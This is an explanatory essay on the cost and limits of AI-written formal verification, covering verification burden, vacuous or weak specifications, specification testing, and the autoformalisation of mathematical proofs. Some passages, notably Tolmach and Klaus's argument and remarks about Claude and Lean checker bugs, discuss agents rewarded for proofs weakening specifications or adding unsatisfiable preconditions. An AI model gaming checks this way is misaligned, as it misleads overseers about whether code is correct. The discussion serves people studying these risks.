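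Much of the remaining difference is probably because the xv6 proof covers compiled code, so it has to deal with details that don't exist in C. The seL4 team also had to write and maintain its proof by hand, which gave it good reason to keep the proof short and reuse what it could. An agent can write the same routine argument thousands of times at little cost. Over 20 person-years, the seL4 team averaged about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, while the xv6 project produced more than that per day.

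Longer proofs still cost somewhat more, because a computer has to check every line and whoever runs the agent pays for every token it writes. But a ratio of 1,600 to 1 for machine-written proof doesn't mean anywhere near 70 times the effort behind seL4's ratio of 23 to 1.

### Verification burden

A better measure is *verification burden*, the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it with only basic testing. If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a function that meets its specification and another 1,000 to prove that it does, the burden is 10, and the verified function takes 11 times as many tokens as the unverified one.

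The two halves of the ratio can be measured in tokens, dollars, computing time or working hours, as long as both use the same unit. seL4's proof took 20 person-years and its kernel took an estimated four or so to write, which gives a burden of about 5. Measured in lines, the ratio is 23, so the proof took less work per line than the code. Comparisons between projects therefore have to use the same unit throughout.

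The seL4 figure is one of very few that anyone can calculate, because most projects don't record the costs of both writing and proving the software. Serbanuta and colleagues' median Lean proof for VeriContest cost $1.20, but the programs came with the benchmark, so there is no writing cost to compare it with. VERINA and CLEVER both separate writing a program from proving it, so their creators could have calculated burdens for hundreds of small tasks if they had logged the tokens used at each stage. Xv6 and the OSS-Fuzz libraries existed before anyone tried to verify them, and nobody knows what it would cost to write them with a current model.

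Even a well-measured burden would apply only to programs like those measured. Practitioners expect it to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in the same field and 10 to 100 between fields, though these are guesses. A single average could therefore be very misleading. A team that budgets for a burden of 5 and meets one of 50 will run out of money with most of its code unproved.

A large initial effort can reduce the work that later proofs require. The work that went into the xv6 team's framework wouldn't need to be repeated for a second kernel, and a proof about a standard C library could serve every program that contains the same compiled code. Leip makes the same point about Zellic's project, where the processor model only has to be built once. The first proof in a new area will therefore tend to look much more laborious than the tenth.

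The ratio should also include people's time, which may soon dominate it. Each CLEVER specification of one type took about 25 minutes to write, on average, and another 15 to review. At $60 an hour, that is $40 per specification, compared with $1.20 per proof on VeriContest. Tolmach and Klaus likewise think the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling the software. Converting fuzz harnesses avoids most of this cost, but only for the properties that a fuzzer already checks.

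### What it might cost to verify OpenSSL

Anthropic and Theorem's work also led to a cost estimate for verifying OpenSSL, the library that handles encryption for a large part of the internet. The reported projection is about $220,000, based on the trend in the number of tokens each proof takes. About 16,000 software packages depend on OpenSSL, so an equal split would come to about $14 per package.

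Employing one experienced engineer for a year costs roughly $220,000, so if the projection is right, a large technology company could easily afford the proof. But anyone who would benefit can wait for someone else to pay, which is the problem Catalini and colleagues describe for verification in general. The proof would cost each project that benefits only $14, but someone would still have to collect the money.

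The projection assumes that the trend in cost per proof holds for a library that is much larger than cJSON and has many more interactions between its parts. Ye and colleagues' agents struggled with those interactions on whole repositories. Proving that OpenSSL doesn't crash would also be far cheaper than proving that its encryption is secure, so the price means little unless it is tied to a specific property.

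Theorem also reportedly sees progress doubling about every two months. If each doubling meant twice as much proof for the same money, a $220,000 proof would cost about $3,400 after a year, a 64-fold improvement. Few trends keep up that pace for long. The easiest savings, such as removing wasted attempts and reusing earlier results, come first, and the price of tokens can't fall below the cost of the electricity used to generate them.

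Theorem sells verification and Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, so both benefit if customers expect proof to become cheap. Rocq can recheck the proofs, but testing the cost projections would require an independent group to repeat the work on a few libraries and publish the full cost.

A one-off price also leaves out maintenance. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact file, and any change to the source, the compiler or its settings can produce a different file. Suppose OpenSSL's proof costs $220,000 and each of its 12 updates a year requires redoing a tenth of it. The repairs would cost $264,000 a year, more than the original proof. They could cost far less if agents can adapt most of the proof automatically. For software that changes every day, the cost of repairs matters more than the price of the first proof.

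### A fair test of keeping pace

Line counts are an unfair way to compare the speed of proof with that of code generation. Claude agents added about a million lines to Bun in 11 days, or some 92,000 lines a day, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified 6,657 lines in 102 days, or 65 lines a day, about 1,400 times slower. But the agents on Bun were translating a working program, while the xv6 team was building a new framework and proving a difficult theorem about a kernel with eight cores. Counting the lines Claude wrote in the Anthropic study would be just as unfair in the other direction, since its 180 million lines of proof far exceed what the agents on Bun produced.

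A fair test would track code changes and proofs in the same software projects. Researchers would choose active projects at random, before knowing which would be easy to verify, and agree on the properties to prove. For several months, they would record every change that AI agents or people made and how long it took for a valid proof to cover the new version. The results would include projects on which the prover failed, as well as the cost of specifications, failed attempts and repairs.

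The main result would be the share of running code that has an up-to-date proof of the agreed properties. Proof is keeping pace for those properties if this share rises as more code is added, and falling behind if it drops, even if the amount of verified code is growing quickly.

The test should also give other methods the same budget. Anthropic and Theorem's planted bugs are a start, but random tests are cheap, and a team that skipped the proof could spend the money on better fuzzing, AI reviewers or both. For a program that reads files from strangers, proof might still be the best use of the money, because an attacker could need only one remaining flaw. For an internal tool that nobody attacks, a few more tests would probably be a better use.

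Repeating the test with newer models would show whether the verification burden is falling, which can't be determined from the price of a proof alone. Suppose a program now costs $100 to write and $1,000 to prove, a burden of 10. If better models cut these costs to $10 and $100, proof will be ten times cheaper, but the burden will still be 10. A company that responds to cheaper code by writing ten times as much would have to spend as much on proof as before to keep the same share of its code verified.

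## Does a verified program do what its user wanted?

However cheap a proof becomes, it shows only that a program meets its specification in a mathematical model of the machine. The program can still fail its user in three ways, which the function `largest` illustrates:

- The specification requires too little. If it doesn't require the result to be in the list, 0 is an acceptable answer for `[-3, -1, -2]`.
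- The specification requires the wrong thing. Suppose the list holds temperatures, and the sensor records 999 whenever it fails. The user wants the highest temperature, but a function that provably returns the largest number will return 999.
- The model of the machine or its surroundings is wrong. The proof may assume that nothing else changes the list while the function reads it. If another part of the program replaces a number halfway through, the function can return a number that is no longer there.

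A proof checker can't detect any of these faults, because the proof is valid in all three cases.

### A verified function that always returns 0

A function can pass formal verification as a maximum function even if it ignores its input. This Dafny code follows an example described by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
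  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line states the postcondition, which here is `MaxCorrect`, a predicate (a named condition) defined in the specification. Despite its name, `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result not be negative, so Dafny accepts a function that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]`. Dafny would also accept the function if `MaxCorrect` defined the maximum correctly but someone deleted the `ensures` line, because the function would then have no postcondition to meet.

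Vempaty and colleagues therefore separate three tests that a single "verified" label runs together:

- Acceptance: the verifier accepts the program.
- Binding: at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification.
- Fidelity: the specification matches what the user asked for.

The code above passes acceptance and binding but fails fidelity. Without the `ensures` line, it passes only acceptance. An automated search of the code for predicate names can test binding in under 10 milliseconds. Nobody can test fidelity completely, but running the finished program on hidden tests gives some evidence.

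To see how much acceptance and binding can differ, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 reproduce a system published in 2025 in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. The model wrote ten programs for each task in three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a bound postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
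| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but only about 31 of those had a bound postcondition. For most of the others, Dafny had established little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

These figures don't show that Opus 4.7 is bad at writing postconditions, because the original system's prompt had no instruction to write them. The example in the prompt has no postcondition, only expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the system they reproduced. They tested only one model and didn't try a different prompt.

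An unbound postcondition can also be meaningful. The line `ensures r == 2 * x` completely specifies a doubling function but fails the binding test because it names no predicate, while a predicate that is always true would pass. This caveat matters little on HumanEval, where 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The benchmark's basic tests showed that most of the code worked, with 92.6% of the programs passing. The 99.1% acceptance rate added almost nothing to that evidence.

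The second experiment used the team's own system, VCG, which rejects any component without a bound postcondition and translates its Dafny programs into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 124 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

A weak or mistaken specification, a bug in the translation to Rust, a fault in the test software or an error in the benchmark could explain such failures. Vempaty and colleagues didn't determine how many failures had each cause. For the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, they checked whether the specification's precondition was equivalent to the benchmark's and whether its postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 specifications passed both checks. Of the 1,545 verified programs, about 15% failed the tests, 51% passed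 the tests but failed the specification checks, and 35% passed everything.

A program in the middle group may well be correct, but its proof isn't a good reason to believe so unless the specification differs from the benchmark's only in harmless ways.

### How well models write specifications

A specification can go wrong in either direction, and the direction determines whether anybody is likely to notice. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the example of searching a sorted list for the leftmost position of a number, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. They show four faulty specifications:

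| Fault in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers | A program that mishandles repeats can pass |
| The postcondition accepts any position where the number occurs | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |
| The precondition admits unsorted lists | A correct binary search fails |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | A correct program fails |

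The last two faults make a proof fail, so somebody will probably investigate, but the first two allow a wrong program to pass with a valid proof.

Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write only the Verus specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, other leading models for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. The models often failed to specify a problem faithfully even when they could write a correct program for it.

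*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. A specification passed if it accepted all the right answers it was tested on, an average of 756 per problem, and none of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed on 1.22%.

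Much of this difficulty came from working in Rocq rather than from understanding the problem. Rocq rejected 22% of Gemini's specifications and 92% of DeepSeek's for errors in the formal language. The test also required a model to prove that each specification accepted the right answers. Gemini was the best of the six models at this, but when the researchers gave it specifications written and reviewed by human experts, it could do so for only 30.49%, barely more than the 28.05% it scored with its own. The 28.05% therefore reflects how well late-2025 models could prove things in Rocq more than how well they could specify a program.

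Later models do better on short problems, and nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's specifications for CLEVER were valid. But the model wrote them from CLEVER's descriptions alone. In practice, people often want a specification for code that already exists, and that code may be wrong.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for C programs. Three models each received a requirement together with a faulty program. In most cases the resulting specification was unusable or the faulty program failed to meet it. When the faulty program met the specification, the model had usually written the program's mistake into it. This happened in over half of such cases across the three models and in 82% for GPT-5.5. Less often, the specification was merely too weak.

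If GPT-5.5 saw the faulty `largest`, for example, it might specify that the result is the largest number in the list or 0, whichever is greater. That describes the code exactly, and a proof that the code meets this specification would be valid for every list. A specification derived from a program can reveal that a later change broke something, but it is poor evidence that the original program was right.

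### Errors in what a proof takes for granted

Experts who write a specification carefully still have to define everything it refers to. The company Succinct found the definitions harder than the proofs when it formalised VEIL, a method for adding privacy to cryptographic proof systems. VEIL rests on about 30 pages of mathematics that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal recounts in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, and people reviewed the definitions over dozens of rounds.

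Claude repeatedly got the order of quantifiers wrong, swapping "for every … there is" with "there is … for every". The swap is easy to overlook in a formula but can greatly change the meaning. For example, "for every account there is a password that opens it" describes an ordinary login system, but with the quantifiers swapped it would mean that a single password opens every account.

Claude also defined the attacker too weakly. Proving such a system secure means proving that no attacker, however it behaves, can convince the verifier of something false. Claude's attacker lacked some information that a real one would have gathered in earlier rounds, so a theorem about it could be true even if a real attacker would succeed.

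According to Dalal, Claude didn't exploit these mistakes. Where an error had made a theorem weaker than the paper's, Claude sometimes proved the stronger version anyway. The project also found an error in the paper itself, which had claimed that one protocol hides its secrets perfectly when it allows a tiny statistical leak. People spent one to two times as long on the formalisation as on writing the paper, instead of the usual ten times. Dalal still recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

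*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested three verified systems that coordinate work across many computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. According to a passage from the study quoted by Faria (2017) in a mailing-list post, the bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the layer that connects the verified code to the rest of the system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking and found none in the verified protocols.

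The compiler CompCert has a similar record. The problems described in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) were all outside its verified parts, mostly in the final step, which prints the processor instructions. Even so, CompCert's releases have had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

Specifications can also contain bugs that let a proof pass without showing that the code is correct. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports several in a C library that Amazon had verified, some of which had lasted for years. Amazon's engineers had relied on review and on code coverage, which tracks the lines that run during a check, but a line can run even when the condition on it has no effect on the result. The researchers found some of the bugs by checking whether the postconditions could be reached, since a condition that is never reached can never fail. One of their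 reports led Amazon to audit the library and related ones, which turned up many similar problems.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries described as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof about how data is stored.

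Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by a developer closely involved in libcrux, is more favourable. It reports that bugs repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components remained free of them. Kobeissi's four cases are a significant exception to that. In both accounts, as in the earlier studies, most bugs are outside the proofs.

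A proof can also be about a different program from the one the user runs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code in etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the model printed in the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In the researchers' benchmark, nearly all the formal models written by leading AI models were grammatical, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real code.

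Errors in the proof checker, such as those in Lean's kernel, are rarer than errors in the definition of what the user wants. They are also easier to guard against, because independent checkers can examine the same proof, while nothing comparable exists for the definition. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura says that two of Lean's checkers are now themselves verified.

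### The dispute over how much this matters

People who expect proof to become routine accept that writing the specification will then be the hard part. Kleppmann thinks this is progress, because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. He also expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation a "manageable risk".

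The comparison with handwritten proofs is fair, but they are a low standard now that models write the proofs. Whether the risk is manageable depends on the checks that follow. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, leading models got 22% to 49% of specifications wrong, far too many to accept without checking.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura predicts that specification will become "the core engineering discipline" as AI takes over implementation. He argues that proof has an advantage over testing because it forces people to state every assumption, and a wrong one will show up as something nobody can prove. Tests, by contrast, will pass if they share a wrong assumption with the code.

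Verification catches a mistake when the specification and the code disagree. An attempt to prove the faulty `largest` against the correct specification fails, and the failure points to the line `best = 0`. But verification misses a mistake that both contain, and models shown faulty code often write specifications that repeat its mistakes. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds when the specification is fixed, but an agent that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.

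Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that an agent rewarded for successful proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug. It could also add a precondition that no input satisfies, so that every program meets the specification. They list the decisions someone has to make before proving anything about a queue shared by several threads, such as whether memory can run out, which operations can be interrupted and whether items must leave in the order they arrived. Their business depends on clients needing help with those decisions, but the record of verified systems supports their argument.

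Keles objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, and to list what the proof assumes. Readers used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts spent years on the proof and their reputations depended on it. AI has removed that reason for confidence. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "verified" software by a thousand.

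Keles also points out that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof. Anyone can run the failing input and see it fail, whereas a proof covers every input and can be wrong about them if one definition is wrong. He is still very optimistic about formal verification. De Moura writes that a specification for a voting system or medical device encodes values that somebody has to choose. The disagreement is about how often people will get the specification right, and that depends on whether there are good ways to check one.

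### Trying the specification on wrong answers

The easiest way to check a specification is to test which answers it accepts. Testing only right answers won't expose a weak specification. For `[5, 3, 7]`, `MaxCorrect` correctly accepts 7, but it also accepts wrong answers such as 0.

A Verus specification is a logical statement that normally can't be run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that compiles it into an ordinary Rust function. They then tested specifications on wrong answers and awkward inputs, some of them taken from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs. The hacks exposed faults that the site's official tests missed. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that this method caught.

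The verifier itself is another source of negative tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 110 Dafny programs. Dafny accepted some code with weak or wrong postconditions, and ordinary tests revealed these faults. Four programs had subtler faults, such as preconditions that admitted too many inputs. The researchers added statements that Dafny should reject (for `largest`, this could be a call with an empty list) and reported an error to Claude Opus 4.5 whenever Dafny accepted one. The model then corrected all four programs.

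*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how much this kind of testing misses. Across 762 tasks, models wrote 13,716 Verus specifications and proofs for Rust programs. Tests with right and wrong answers rejected 23.6% of the specifications whose proofs Verus had accepted. Of the specifications that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the benchmark's reference specifications.

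One specification in the study was for a function that returns the shortest of several lists. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be one of the lists, so given `[1, 2]` and `[3]`, it would accept `[9]`. Checking the specification against a wrong answer of the right length exposes the fault immediately, but somebody has to think of trying one.

The other 36.8% aren't all faulty, since a failed proof of equivalence doesn't show that two specifications differ. A generated specification can also fail the comparison because it guarantees more than the reference does. As with CLEVER, the references themselves needed checking. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and judged that 36 probably had defects. They repaired one by adding a missing guarantee, and ten of the 11 specifications that had not matched it were equivalent to the repaired version.

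Testing a specification with wrong answers is worthwhile because it catches many faults with little effort. But it can't show that the specification is right for every input, just as testing a program can't show that the program is. And if whoever wrote the tests shares a misunderstanding with the specification's writer, the tests won't reveal it.

### Specifications that a user can read

Only the user knows what the user wanted, so another approach is to write the specification in language that the user can confirm. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, do this for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. Their system, Astrogator, uses formal queries that look like English. This is one of them:

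`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

Each word in the formal query has a fixed meaning, and "remote" resolves an ambiguity in the request. When the researchers asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, they meant both paths to be on the remote computer, but all six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer. A user who read the formal query would see which computer each path was on.

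The queries also leave out details that most users couldn't check. To install the Python package numpy on a Debian system, a program has to use the name `python3-numpy`, and models often get such names wrong. The query uses only the name "numpy", and Astrogator looks up the right one in a knowledge base. It then simulates the program's effect on files, users and installed software for all relevant cases, and compares the result with the query.

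On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's programs were correct and Astrogator accepted the 8% of incorrect programs it didn't identify, about 91% of the accepted programs would be correct. That would make it a useful filter, but it would provide a much weaker guarantee than people associate with proof.

Councilman and colleagues didn't test the step that matters most here, which is turning a user's request into a query that captures it. They wrote the queries themselves, left the translation from requests to future work, and didn't measure whether users notice a subtly wrong query. Astrogator can also list what a program assumes beyond the query, such as that git is already installed, and let the user approve or reject those assumptions. The researchers skipped this in their evaluation and accepted any program that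 satisfied the query.

Users may not notice when a verified program doesn't do what they wanted. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on faulty ones. In a review meant to catch mistakes, this bias is worse than a tendency to reject.

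Participants in Siu and colleagues' study had to read a technical notation called signal temporal logic and work out the consequences of several rules at once. A query about moving a file is much easier to read. But the query notation can stay simple only because Ansible's tasks are simple, and Councilman and colleagues expect the approach to work best for specialised languages like Ansible's. For anything more complicated, better presentation may help more than a new language. Succinct had Claude build a page that showed each English theorem beside its Lean version, and reviewers found most of the errors in the definitions only after they had that page.

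A user can also check the consequences of a specification instead of the specification itself. Few people could judge a formal description of the sensor task, but anyone who knows the sensor would reject 999 as Tuesday's highest temperature.

### Testing what the proof leaves out

Most bugs in verified systems are outside the proofs, so testing is most useful there. For example, kirancodes had Claude fuzz lean-zip, the verified version of zlib. Claude ran 16 fuzzers and more than 105 million tests over about 19 hours. kirancodes had first removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't realize the code was verified and give up early.

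The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Besides the fault in Lean's runtime, they found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. If a 156-byte file was labeled as containing several exabytes of data, the program would try to reserve that much memory. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had written a theorem about opening archives.

Differential testing can also compare a formal model with the program it represents, which Tolmach and Klaus suggest doing when no proof connects the two. Such testing could quickly reveal that a model of etcd came from a textbook rather than from its code. They add that fixing a fault in a mechanical translator corrects every later translation, while fixing a language model's mistake corrects only that output.

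A test runs the real program on a real machine, including parts that nobody specified, so it can catch faults that a proof doesn't cover. But neither would help with the 999 reading unless somebody realised that it isn't a temperature.

### Small specifications for large programs

A short specification is easier to get right than a long one, and some large programs have short specifications. The main theorem about lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, takes only a few lines, and a reader can understand it without knowing how compression works. Similarly, Anthropic and Theorem's proofs that 123 libraries don't crash all use the same simple idea of what a crash is.

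But short specifications leave a lot out. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy the round-trip theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or other programs to be able to open it. The AI that built lean-zip also ran zlib's existing tests, which would have caught a compressor like this.

De Moura suggests another way to keep specifications manageable, which is to use a slow program that is obviously correct. For `largest`, it could be this:

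```python
def slow_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-1]
```

This sorts the list and takes the last number. It does more work than necessary, but most programmers could check it at a glance. An AI could then write a faster version and prove that the two always return the same number. A user can also run the slow program on real data before anyone attempts a proof, and might notice the 999.

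However, a program used as a specification can be too strict. If two lists tie for shortest, a slow program that looks for the shortest has to choose one, and a fast program that chooses the other would fail the comparison even though both answers are right. The method also requires a simple version that is slow but obviously correct, which is easy to write for sorting but not for a web browser.

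*The Specification Spectrum* says that a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, a problem it calls "specification inversion." Keles also thinks software gets harder to specify the closer it is to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula.

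Most applications contain both kinds of software, so a team can verify a few short, important properties and leave the rest to tests and people. For a banking app, one property could be that a transfer takes as much from one account as it adds to another. Even this specification needs a second line, because a program that sends the money to the wrong person would satisfy the first.

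## Can outputs other than code be verified?

Most of what people ask language models for isn't code, and very little of it comes with a specification. How much a machine can check depends on the kind of output. A machine can check an entire mathematical proof once someone has written it in a formal language. In a factual report, it can compare names, dates and figures with a source, but it can only estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing. Checking a research finding may take a new experiment, and whether advice is good depends on what the user wants and what happens next.

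### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing the gap and published a 129-page proof in 1995.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. Dozens of agents produced 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They used about six billion output tokens, including reasoning and failed attempts, or about 460 per line of the finished proof. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about what to prove next.

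The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records every theorem statement and the statements it depends on. An agent could pick an unproved statement, work on it separately, and search for results other agents had already proved.

Fermat's Last Theorem was the last unformalised theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalise it using a more modern proof. He explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude instead followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument.

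Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result, because Lean checked every step and the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The remaining risk is that Claude proved the wrong statement, just as a program can be proved to meet a specification that is too weak. The team used a program called a comparator to confirm that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib. That statement is short and concerns only whole numbers, so a person can check it. The agents also defined many complicated objects, but a mistake in one of those definitions couldn't make the final theorem false, because its statement doesn't mention those objects.

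In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem with a short statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how people rushed to check it with con-leche, a formally verified program he had just created. A public collection now includes 36 checkers for Lean proofs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

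### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

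Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for formalisation, because all three withdrawals came from a single error and a manuscript picked at random had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code. A better argument is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had formalised it.

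Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code don't even state the paper's main theorem in Lean, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that it covered their main results.

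Buzzard therefore recommends running some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. In mid-November he noted that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Such tests can include listing the axioms and comparing the statement with a trusted one, as the Fermat project shows. A new result may have no trusted statement to compare with, so a mathematician has to write one or read the AI's version very carefully.

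People still have to read the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. In October, theHigherGeometer quoted a comment saying that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. According to the comment, someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it.

Mathematicians can also formalise their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he uses AI to verify his papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Authors are well placed to do this because they know what each theorem should mean.

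### Does the formal proof match the written one?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The Lean proofs in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* show that for some smooth starting conditions and smooth external forces, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The theorem doesn't show that this can happen without an external force.

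OpenAI formalised a 166-page proof in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares this with a 2005 estimate that a person takes 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, which is only the blogger's guess, the proof would have taken a person 132,800 hours to formalise.

Autoformalisation means using a machine to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that a theorem checked in Lean is proved. But they object that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written proof and so doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

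To illustrate the problem, they use the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When the user asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The claim now has a formal proof, but the user's proof is still wrong.

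When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof. Lean checks only whether the steps lead to the final statement, so the accepted proof can differ from the written one. If the written argument has a mistake, the model has to find another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- A lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker.
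- The paper and the Lean proof use different formulas to limit the size of the same quantity. The paper's argument cites a published result, while the Lean proof manages with a more elementary one.

Lean accepted the complete proof without the paper's versions, so the final theorem doesn't depend on them. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim those versions are wrong. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper or use the four-derivative lemma in another proof, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down.

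One remedy is to compare the paper with the Lean code one lemma at a time. Bastounis and colleagues found checking by hand very slow, but when they pointed GPT-6 Astra to each passage, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. A model can also report a change when it makes one. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* describes a case in which the blogger asked Claude to verify some formulas from an old post. Claude pointed out a misprint and proved the corrected version.

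### Why perfect translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully and recognise every text that has no faithful translation. Suppose a textbook takes an equation that involves *n* and some other unknowns. It defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and observes that:

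(*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1

This looks easy to translate because it is true of any number, but *r* may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, then no *n* fits the definition, and *r* is undefined. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the statement, but Lean doesn't require this. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the translation would set *r* to 1, and Lean would accept the proof.

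To know when to refuse, the translator has to determine whether a suitable *n* exists, and this is harder than the halting problem. Even a device that could instantly determine whether an equation has a solution for a particular *n* would not always settle this. The translator could use it to try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would have its answer if it found an *n* with no solution. But if every number so far had a solution, a later one might still have none. Bastounis and his co-authors then construct harder and harder versions of the problem, without limit.

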